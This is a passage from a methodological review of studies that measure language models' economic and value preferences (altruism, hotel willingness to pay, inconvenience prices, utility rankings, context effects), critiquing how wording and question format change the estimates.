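Here m, q and e are the weights on money, inequality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and q can be negative, which means the model's choices favor inequality. The altruism share, a, is 0 if the choices put weight only on the model's own money and 0.5 if they weight both players' money equally.

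With no assigned character, all three models had an altruism share of about 0.5 in the simple tests and close to 0 in every game. They also put much less weight on the environment in the games. Inequality mattered little in either setting, unlike in the Federal Reserve estimates. A share of 0.5 means valuing both players' money equally, which favors the largest total however it is split, so the simple tests suggest altruism without much aversion to inequality.

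Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because the difference remains in the last round of each game, when there is no future to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves in that round than their preferences in the simple tests predicted.

The tasks differ in ways that could justify some of the gap. The recipient in the simple tests is passive, while the partner in the games also makes decisions and earns money. The simple tests offer money for a stated environmental cause or the retirement of real pollution permits, whereas the games use abstract environmental units. The researchers did not give people both sets of tasks, so it isn't clear how large a gap would be normal for people.

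The researchers gave the language models 23 characters with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and compared the preferences estimated in each game. Estimates from different games generally matched each other about as well as they matched the instructions. For the environment and money, they matched each other better than they matched the simple tests. A model of behaviour fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another, without refitting, at least as accurately as assuming that the language model followed its instructions perfectly.

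But much of that agreement probably comes from the characters. A model told to care only about the environment should behave similarly in different games, whatever its default preference. Even with that instruction, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

Two of the same researchers also worked on a study with a similar result, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked eight models six questions about dividing points with another person, then had them play the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game and take 75% of a growing pot. People who give more in the six questions also cooperate more in the game, but the researchers found no such relationship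 on average among the models.

The comparison covered only eight models, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Three of the models also usually failed a comprehension test for the game. But the six questions were unreliable even on their own. Reversing the order of the answers changed the scores, and GPT-5.4's answers went from selfish to generous when it was asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

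### How much should carry over?

People's preferences, such as risk aversion and generosity, also vary between tasks, but people tend to keep their rank relative to others. Abels and colleagues note that researchers trust the simple tests for people because the scores are reliable and predict behaviour when real money is at stake. A fair standard for models is therefore that their ranking should mostly hold across tasks, and that changes in level should have a plausible reason. The patience estimates fail this standard. The sharing estimates meet it in some stories but do poorly when researchers use simple tests to predict choices in games.

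The best evidence that a preference carries over between tasks is for risk. All but one of the models that Sun and colleagues tested kept the same order of caution across three tasks. But the order did not hold for how strongly the models responded as the danger increased, so a company that knew which model was more cautious on average would still not know which one would react more sharply. The portfolio estimates don't resolve this, because Buchanan and Foster leave open whether their models' risk aversion extends beyond portfolios.

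## Money values for hotel rooms, flights and inconvenience under reworded questions

An assistant that books hotels has to decide how much extra a harbour view is worth. Choice experiments can express such trade-offs in money, and a money value is easier to judge than a coefficient for caution or altruism. It is also easy to check, because two wordings of the same question should give the same value.

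### 240 pairs of hotel rooms

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) takes its hotel rooms from a 2015 study of people's choices, which Masiero, Heo and Pan designed with the managers of a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differ in price, view, floor, hotel club access, free minibar contents, smartphone availability and whether the booking is refundable. Reusens and colleagues randomly paired the 480 possible rooms into 240 dilemmas, using each room once.

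Reusens and colleagues told each model that it was the assistant of a user who relied on it for all decisions, and that it should answer only A or B. They used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at temperature 0. They also tried four smaller models but excluded them because their choices depended too little on the attributes, followed the order of the options, or implied a preference for higher prices.

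Willingness to pay is again the effect of an attribute divided by the effect of one dollar. The researchers had put all the attributes on a common scale before fitting the model, so the calculation has to undo that step:

willingness to pay = (attribute estimate / its standard deviation) / (price estimate / its standard deviation)

Gemini's estimates were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price. Half the rooms had club access, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and access raises the log-odds by 9.94/0.5, or 19.9. The five prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, have a standard deviation of HK$565.7, so each extra Hong Kong dollar lowers the log-odds by 13.25/565.7, or 0.0234. Dividing 19.9 by 0.0234 gives a value of about HK$849, or US$110, for club access.

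The table shows all the values in Hong Kong dollars. The second figure for each model comes from a run with the two rooms in each pair swapped.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
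| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |

People would pay most for the view, while the choices of all three models imply the highest value for the club. The models' choices also imply a much higher value for free cancellation than people's do. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures for comparison and don't treat them as correct answers, which is sensible because the data come from one hotel in 2015. Adjusting for inflation raises the human figures by about 18% but doesn't change the pattern.

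Llama's values for the club and free cancellation are both higher than HK$1,600, the largest possible price difference between two rooms. Pairs that differed only in price and one of these features therefore could not test the values. The estimates depend on pairs in which the cheaper room had other advantages, and on the assumption that the values of different attributes can simply be added together.

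The researchers' estimates also imply a money value for position bias. Being listed first was worth HK$660 to HK$960 to Llama and HK$100 to HK$150 to Gemini, while GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room. The logit model includes a term for this bias, but swapping the order of the rooms still raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365. Llama's value for the view fell to HK$193 in the published results, although the printed estimates for that run imply HK$363. One of the tables seems to have the estimates for view and floor switched.

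### Rewording the room descriptions

Reusens and colleagues rewrote the room descriptions in three ways, one of them a terse list, and ran each version in both orders. Gemini's values changed little. GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied most for the view, the club and the smartphone, with some values below zero.

Wording may not explain all of this variation. When the researchers kept the original wording but paired the rooms differently, several of Llama's values for the view and floor fell outside the range that the paraphrases produced. An estimate from 240 choices is therefore uncertain even when the wording stays the same.

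Llama's choices also depended less on the attributes than GPT-4o's or Gemini's did. The study measures this with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the attributes don't help predict the choices and 1 when they predict them perfectly. It was 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. Llama responded least to price too, which can make its money values unstable in the same way as the risk-aversion estimates for some small models.

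Changing how much the prompt said about an attribute had a larger effect. Omitting any mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the club's value for all three models. Adding two sentences about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. They are probably right, but breakfast has value, so a model isn't necessarily inconsistent if it would pay less for the club when the prompt doesn't mention breakfast. A fairer test would vary the length of a description while keeping its facts the same.

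When the researchers also described the user as a business traveller who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company paid for everything, Gemini's value for club access rose to HK$92,562. This figure isn't meaningful as a price, because cost should hardly matter when the company is paying, and dividing by a cost effect close to zero gives an enormous number.

For a student on a tight budget, the problem was the opposite: Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so its money values couldn't be estimated. Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of the dilemmas, and the few exceptions produced some negative values, such as −HK$190 for club access with Llama. Showing the model three earlier dilemmas in which the user had picked the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by between 6 and 10.

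These shifts mostly follow the user's description, so they are not evidence of instability. But a money value is meaningful only when the model is trading money against something else.

### Dividing a choice among the words of the question

Mohammadi found that adding invisible characters to a flight question changed the model's answer. He also tried to measure how much of a choice comes from the prices and travel times and how much from the rest of the prompt. These effects are hard to separate because words depend on each other for meaning. For example, "costs" and "$200" mean little unless they appear together.

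He used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Suppose "costs" and "$200" have no effect separately but together raise the log-odds of choosing flight A by 2. Whichever goes into the prompt first adds 0 and the other then adds 2, so averaging over both orders gives each a credit of 1.

The full flight question has 49 pieces, including line breaks, which can go in far too many orders to try them all. Mohammadi sampled 1,000 orders and put an underscore in place of each missing word. He then added up the sizes of all the credits, ignoring whether they favoured A or B, and calculated the share that went to the two prices and two travel times. These are the medians over 16 versions of the question:

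| Model | Share for prices and travel times |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% |

For Muse Glimmer, the instruction to answer with a single letter received 40.1% of the credit, far more than the flights' attributes.

In ten of the 16 questions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other. All four models chose the better flight in all ten, with a probability above 0.9, so the wording does not determine 91% of Muse Glimmer's choices.

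The shares are low partly because only four of the 49 pieces are attributes, which would get 8.2% if every piece received equal credit. When Mohammadi treated all the other words as a single piece, Qwen's share rose from 19.1% to 64.7%. The credits also measure the change from a page of underscores, which is an unrealistic prompt. Removing one price or travel time from the complete question given to Muse Glimmer moved the log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3, several times that attribute's Shapley value.

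A second version of the audit is easier to interpret because it uses only complete questions. Mohammadi made ten small edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or a comma with a semicolon, added a $150 change in the price of flight A, and tested every combination of the eleven changes. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the 16 questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit in three quarters of the questions. The comparison slightly understates the relative effect of the price, because it adds up the sizes of the ten credits even though some of the edits push in opposite directions. Even so, the wording effects are a real problem, because a researcher might reasonably have written any of these versions.

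### Choosing a wording for its result

Sellers write "only $200" to make a price look small. When Mohammadi added "only" to the original question, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. From this result alone, a researcher could have reported that the model responds to framing as a customer would.

He then repeated the test in all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. Adding "only" raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The average effect was close to zero.

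Mohammadi calls it prompt hacking when a researcher chooses a wording, deliberately or not, for the result it produces. This is easy to do by accident, because someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one that gives sensible answers may think they have fixed a faulty question when they have selected the answer they expected.

This is why Mohammadi wants researchers to declare in advance which changes affect only presentation. Testing every combination of the ten edits and the price change takes 2,048 prompts per question, which is feasible with a language model but impossible with human subjects.

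### A steady price can come from a simple rule

Mohammadi also calculated willingness to pay, using flights, hotels at different distances from the city centre, and smartphones with different amounts of storage. The results look much more stable than the choices. The last column covers every combination of his edits that gave a usable estimate.

| | Value if both advantages count equally | Four models, original wording | Four models, all wordings |
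|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, per hour saved | $50 | $51 to $61 | $44 to $86 |
| Hotels, per mile closer | $15 | $12 to $17 | $11 to $29 |
| Smartphones, per gigabyte | $0.78 | $0.68 to $0.98 | $0.52 to $1.64 |

The second column suggests a reason for this stability. Flights cost either $200 or $350 and took either two or five hours. If a model gives one point each to the cheaper flight and the faster flight, however large the difference, then $150 counts for as much as three hours, which works out to $50 an hour. The same rule gives $15 a mile for the hotels and $0.78 a gigabyte for the smartphones. Most of the estimates for the original wording are close to these figures.

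Mohammadi correctly points out that the algebra doesn't force the estimates towards these ratios. But a model that merely counts advantages would produce them, and the design can't distinguish such a model from one that values an hour at $50.

His estimates for the two Gemma models fell to about $25 an hour when the prompt described a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices. This result fits a second rule, in which a model always chooses the cheaper flight, uses travel time only when the prices are equal, and is equally confident in both cases. In this design, the calculation gives exactly $25 an hour for a model that follows this rule, even though it would never pay anything to save time.

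Doubling the price difference to $300 would test both explanations. A model that really values an hour at $50 would still do so, while the model that counts advantages would now seem to value it at $100. To be meaningful, a money value should therefore stay about the same when the numbers in the options change, as well as across 1,024 rewordings.

### Paying people to wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or decline offers on a user's behalf, such as a refund for delaying an appointment by an hour. Other offers involved walking to a different address, waiting longer for food or receiving a painful electric shock. The payments ranged from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, and each model answered every offer five times. They defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment at which a model accepts half the time.

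These prices varied widely across models. For a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about €1, GPT-4o required about €149, and Mixtral 8x22B rejected even €1,000.

The researchers then changed the waiting prompt in ten ways. They asked for reasoning before the answer, wrote in the first person, stated that the user was a man or a woman, specified an appointment with a doctor, lawyer or hairdresser, or translated the prompt into French, Dutch or Chinese. The table shows the price of an hour's wait, in euros, for the original prompt and six of these changes.

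| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.82 | 5.32 | 7.95 | 11.09 |
| Reasoning first | under 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 3.23 | 0.55 | 10.50 |
| First person | 1.19 | 0.92 | 4.41 | 2.49 | 2.93 | 6.74 |
| Lawyer | 0.10 | 0.96 | 3.36 | 8.90 | 2.10 | 12.60 |
| French | 0.37 | 6.14 | 3.95 | 7.40 | 90.32 | 16.34 |
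| Dutch | 0.52 | 1.72 | 2.59 | 10.88 | over 1,000 | 29.99 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | over 1,000 | 4.26 | 4.76 | over 1,000 | 5.94 |

Language had the largest effect overall, raising the price in 16 of 18 cases. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version, but in Chinese the model refused €1,000.

Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were inferring the local cost of living from the language. They found little support for this, because French, Dutch and Chinese don't point to countries where living costs are so much higher. Their experiment doesn't establish another cause, since translation changes every word of the prompt at once and a model's training text in another language may reflect different habits about money and time.

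Some models may also be worse at some languages. All three cases above €1,000 came from Llama and Mixtral. A model that turns down every offer may not be responding to the amount offered. For the other four models, no translation changed the price by more than a factor of 3.5. For Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, first-person wording changed the price by a larger factor than any translation did.

The method also assumes that a model becomes more willing to accept as the payment rises, which wasn't always true. Some models accepted most payments in a range but refused exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. In at least one of the four scenarios, every model tended to reject money for no inconvenience, such as waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often called the offer suspicious. Cedro and colleagues note that people are wary of free money too. Asking models to reason first made both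 oddities less common, but also made decisions noisier and lowered the price for all six models.

### Two ways to ask for a dollar amount

A researcher can also ask a model for a dollar amount instead of having it choose between options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such amounts were consistent with each other. They gave six models a short description of a user, for example someone whose main priority is a low fare, and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. In the first, the model estimated the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, it saw two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

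A model's answers about single items and about pairs should agree if each item has one dollar value and the user wants the largest difference between value and price. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y, and the tickets cost $360 and $220. X is then worth $40 more than its price, and Y is worth $80 more. The model should therefore answer "$40" when asked how much Y's price could rise before the user stopped preferring it to X.

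A second check uses only questions about pairs of flights. The adjustment between X and Y should equal the adjustment between X and a third flight, Z, plus the adjustment between Z and Y.

Ford and colleagues collected 15 answers to every question and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers per model. On the first check, the two kinds of question produced significantly different amounts for 42% of the pairs with Qwen 3.6 27B and for 88% with Llama 3.3 70B. The newer commercial models did no better than most, with 77% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 83% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two kinds of question clearly led to different preferred offers for six of the 48 pairs with Claude and for one with GPT-5.5.

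The second check found smaller disagreements, and the two methods almost never favoured different offers. But the disagreements grew when the researchers split a comparison into more steps. On four test comparisons, GPT-OSS 120B's average disagreement rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16.

The researchers measured a model's overall inconsistency by finding the dollar values that best fitted all its answers and calculating the typical remaining error. This error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions were unusually demanding. They used only three rooms, rated from half a star to five stars, at prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so just three values had to fit 23 answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers about flights.

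Qwen had a low rate of significant disagreements, but it also had the largest remaining error of the six models for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a disagreement harder to detect, so the low rate doesn't show that Qwen was the most consistent model.

A mismatch can be rational, because the test assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price. A tenant with a tight budget may care more about a $200 increase when the rent is already high. This could explain some of the mismatches over apartments, but it is less convincing for flights that differ by a few hours.

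Ford and colleagues also acknowledge that people are inconsistent, and that wording affects how much they say they would pay. They argue that the important question is whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, and propose asking people the same questions. That comparison matters to a researcher who wants a substitute for survey respondents. It is less useful to someone building a booking tool, because however inconsistent people are, the tool may still recommend a different flight depending on which kind of question its developer chose.

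### When the ranking survives but the amounts do not

In these experiments, rankings were often more stable than money values. In the hotel study, club access ranked first for all three models in both orders, although its value changed by 9% to 18%. Gemini 2.0 Flash required the least money to wait in ten of the 11 prompt versions that Cedro and colleagues tried, but the amount ranged from under €0.10 to €1.19.

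These results reasonably support the conclusion that Gemini 2.0 Flash gives up a user's time for less money than the other five models do, but they don't support the specific figure of €0.20 an hour.

This is partly because a choice experiment calculates each money value by dividing a feature's effect on choices by the effect of price. If a new wording makes a model half as sensitive to price and changes nothing else, all the money values double, but their ranking and the ratios between them stay the same. In the hotel study, GPT-4o valued club access 1.9 times as much as free cancellation in the original order and 2.0 times as much in the swapped one. Such ratios may still be worth reporting where the dollar values are unstable.

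But predicting most decisions about what to buy requires the sizes of the values as well as their ranking, because real rooms combine several features. Although club access ranks first for both Llama and GPT-4o, their values imply different choices between a room with the club and an equally priced one with free cancellation and a smartphone. In the original order, club access is worth HK$1,349 and the other two features together HK$1,089 by GPT-4o's values, compared with HK$1,874 and HK$2,903 by Llama's.

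Ford and colleagues point out that a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee consistent dollar values either. Suppose a model judges B to be $10 better than A, C $10 better than B, and C $50 better than A. The order is clear, but no set of dollar values fits all three answers.

When amounts change with the wording, researchers should report the range across wordings instead of a single figure with a small standard error. A range can still predict some choices. The payment Claude 3.5 Sonnet required for an hour's wait ranged from €5.94 to €29.99 across the 11 prompts. It would therefore usually decline €2 and accept €50 under any of them, but whether it accepted €10 would depend on the wording.

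## Repeated questions, other question formats and deployment settings

In the experiments on hotel rooms and waiting times, rewording the questions changed rankings less than it changed money values. The best evidence that language models have coherent preferences also concerns rankings. It comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 possible events.

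### 500 outcomes on one scale

The events included receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. Each question presented two of these events, and the model replied with the letter of the one it would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the options and pooled the answers from both orders.

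They then fitted a random utility model. Unlike the logit model, it uses normally distributed noise, and each outcome has its own amount:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the size of its noise, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both have noise of size 1, the model picks x 76% of the time.

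Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with altered spelling and punctuation, different phrasings of the question, and option labels such as "Red" and "Blue". In another test, they put the question after a long passage of software work. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another, and changing the temperature made almost no difference.

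This doesn't necessarily contradict the waiting-time experiment, where translating the prompt multiplied the price some models put on waiting, because a correlation across 500 such different outcomes mostly reflects the large differences between them. A model can prefer $500,000 to $10, and either to an asteroid impact, in every language without having a fixed price for an hour's wait. The low rate of circular preferences has the same limitation, because three outcomes picked at random are rarely close in value. The results are good evidence that large models rank very different outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence that they are consistent on close trade-offs, such as how much profit to give up for higher wages.

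### Choosing a task and then doing it

The kayak choices in that study were answers to hypothetical questions, which economists call stated preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Economists call choices with real consequences revealed preferences.

In one experiment, the models chose between Quora-style questions from ten categories. In another, they chose between professional tasks from nine industries. Wang and colleagues fitted a logit model with a separate term for position bias.

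The models had largely similar preferences. They tended to choose explaining concepts and troubleshooting over recommending products and making ethical judgements. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically large enough that the most popular would be chosen over the least popular 97% of the time. The rank correlation between two models' orderings of the categories, which is 1 for identical orderings, was typically about 0.79. For the industries it was 0.5 to 0.6, with scientific and technical work near the top and real estate at the bottom.

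The models also tended to avoid tedious work. Given a choice between, say, sorting 20 words and sorting 40, they picked the shorter version more often than they did for creative tasks of similar length, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

*Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a smaller study of twelve tasks, also found agreement between models. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on whether each task's rating was positive or negative, though the sizes of their ratings sometimes differed greatly.

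Almost every model that Wang and colleagues tested preferred "leisure" questions to the other categories, but this result needs more caution. To create the leisure questions, they let models write about anything they liked and then had an AI write questions that would lead to similar answers. The questions in the other categories came from real Quora users. The models also preferred well-written questions, so the leisure questions may have been popular partly because they were better written.

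As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had circular preferences less often. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with strong position biases, the correlation between capability and circular preferences weakened only slightly for the Quora questions, from −0.67 to −0.60. For the professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models. More capable models may therefore look more coherent on those tasks mainly because they have less position bias.

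Agreement between models shows that their choices are not arbitrary, but any one of them might still choose differently in another setting. Models that learned from similar text could share a preference that holds only in some settings.

### Several orderings behind one average

These studies describe each model with a single ranking and treat inconsistent answers as noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether one ranking is enough.

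One study tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models compared jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four versions of the instructions, with random letters as labels. None of the tasks is economic, but the problem they test for could affect any choice experiment.

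All seven models failed the first test, the strict version of transitivity. It requires that a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall and compared it with a baseline, the shortfall that a single noisy ranking would produce. They also repeated the test within each combination of wording and order, so mixing the prompts can't explain the failures. The shortfall exceeded the baseline by amounts ranging from about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 on the runaway-car dilemmas to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

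This test rules out a single ranking only if every item has the same kind of noise. Choices generated by Mazeika and colleagues' model can fail it too, because the model allows some outcomes to be much noisier than others. For example, it could produce choices of A over B 54% of the time, B over C 98% and A over C only 58%. Their model can't produce a circle in the underlying majority choices, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues do give an example of a circle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

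Their alternative is a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, it draws one of the rankings at random, with some more likely than others. It then either tosses a fair coin or follows the logit formula for that ranking:

P(i over j) = sum over rankings k of π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × L(k)]

Here π(k) is the probability of using ranking k, α(k) is the chance of a coin toss, and L(k) is the ordinary logit probability under that ranking.

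A model that switches between consistent rankings can make choices that are circular overall. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The best-fitting single logit ranking predicts an even split for every pair.

A model with several rankings will always fit the data used to build it at least as well as a model with one, so Chawla and colleagues tested both on new pairs. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted both models to the rest and compared their squared errors on the hidden pairs, repeating this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases, the model with several rankings predicted at least as well as the model with one. Its predictions improved most on half-lives and the runaway-car dilemmas, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

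The estimated number of rankings is less reliable than the improvement in prediction. For OLMo 3, the method found the equivalent of almost five equally common rankings of city populations, although extra rankings improved predictions only slightly on that task. In tests with artificial data, the method also became less accurate when there were five true rankings.

### Why more repetition does not help

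Suppose one model always uses the same ranking but only slightly prefers higher wages to higher dividends, so it picks wages 60% of the time. Another strongly prefers wages in 60% of its answers and dividends in the other 40%. Both pick wages equally often, and asking this question ten thousand times would only measure the 60% more precisely. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to test how well a single ranking explains each model's choices across many pairs.

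The difference matters to users, who usually see one answer. Averaged over many answers, the second model would appear to balance the interests of staff and shareholders, even though no single answer does so.

But the extra rankings may not represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, for example, show confusion about a fact. It placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, 3rd in rankings that accounted for about 41% of its answers and 41st in its most common ranking. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate multiple rankings from noise correlated across items, and that they have no independent confirmation of the rankings they found.

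The paper presents the rankings as a description of behaviour and doesn't claim that a model contains them. That claim would be hard to defend for a model that answers immediately, because almost nothing random happens before it answers. A reasoning model, though, could settle on different priorities in different lines of reasoning. Comparing several choices made within one line of reasoning would help show whether it does.

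### The same choice inside a Reddit post

Tests that repeat a question usually keep the setting the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the setting, which they call the deployment context. They asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A neutral version gave only the question. The prompt named the setting before and after the options, and the model reasoned within that setting before choosing.

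Their main test used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, including sums of money, lives saved in different regions and threats to the model itself. Each model compared every pair 20 times in each setting. The rank correlation between settings averaged 0.96, which is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. With 50 outcomes, reversing the order within every block of seven neighbours would still give a correlation of 0.96.

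The detailed results changed more. The second column of this table shows how many outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least two settings. For the third column, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the ratio between the utilities of each pair of outcomes, then divided that ratio's largest value across the five settings by its smallest.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Median change in utility ratio |
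|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |

The last column averages 2.47. This overstates the typical difference between two settings, which was a factor of 1.55, because it compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest. Random errors of about 10% in each estimate would be enough to put the largest about 26% above the smallest.

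Trhlik and colleagues also found that the ratio between the utilities of a life and a large sum of money changed by a factor of 1.89. This is a change in relative utility, although they describe it as the monetary value of a life nearly doubling. In *Utility Engineering*, utility often rose with the logarithm of a quantity. If that also holds for money, doubling the utility takes far more than twice the dollars.

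Even so, these results weaken one of the best-known claims in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, but researchers should report such a figure with the setting in which they measured it. The neutral prompt led to formal, essay-like reasoning, and its rankings differed from the others more than those of any setting except Reddit, so it is not a natural baseline.

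### A new setting is more than a new wording

Replacing "choose" with "select" leaves the task unchanged, but asking for a Reddit post changes the audience, the style and often the point of view. The Reddit setting still contains no information about which option is better, unlike the company details in the strategy experiments.

To compare the two effects, Trhlik and colleagues had models rank 15 countries on qualities such as culture and life expectancy in a separate test. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). They did not report the same comparison for the 50 outcomes, so it is less certain how much of that variation ordinary rewording would have caused.

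A change of setting may alter the model's preferences, or only its prediction of what readers want. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish the two. A model writing for Reddit may be imitating a typical Reddit user, in which case a different answer would be a reasonable response to the request. That defence is less convincing when the choice has consequences outside the text. For example, a firm would not want a budget decision to depend on whether its assistant was drafting a press release or a video script.

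Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B the least. This is compatible with the finding that preferences become more coherent as models improve, because a capable model can be consistent within each setting and still adapt more strongly between settings. Llama's choices may also be noisier, which would make real changes harder to detect.

### Choosing, pricing and declining to choose

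Changing the form of the question can reverse a model's preference even when the setting stays the same. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In its example, a business has two sales leads. One has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and the other has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first lead but puts a higher price on the second.

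The post describes the two leads as equal in expected value, but they are worth $240 and $280 on average. Pricing the second lead higher is therefore reasonable, and so is choosing the first out of caution. Doing both is inconsistent, because a business cautious enough to choose the first lead should also be willing to sell the riskier one for less. People show the same pattern, which economists call preference reversal.

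Most of the experiments so far also did not let models decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. They then gave the models 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which each action supported different values. They ranked 16 values from each set of answers and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists.

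In some versions, the models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended on the situation. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
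| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore seem to follow its general principles or ignore them, depending on which buttons the researcher provides.

### What forced choice adds

Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model has a clear priority in 40 of them and no real leaning in the other 80, forcing it to choose still produces 120 winners. Mahajan and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives the same answer whether the gap between two output scores is tiny or huge. Asking each question in both orders cancels a habit of picking the first option, but not a slight attraction to the word "truthfulness". The results for those 80 pairs, two thirds of the total, would then reflect differences too small to matter, yet they could easily determine the ranking.

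Allowing neutral answers removes many of these accidental winners, which is probably why the correlation rose. At least 48% of each model's answers to the general questions were neutral, so the models had often been undecided when the forced version made them choose.

Dropping neutral answers creates another problem, though. If a model answers "it depends" whenever privacy conflicts with another value, except in one comparison that privacy wins, then privacy has a perfect record and ranks first. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, some models made very few decisive choices. There may have been too few to rank the values, so a correlation near zero in that version doesn't show that the models contradicted their principles.

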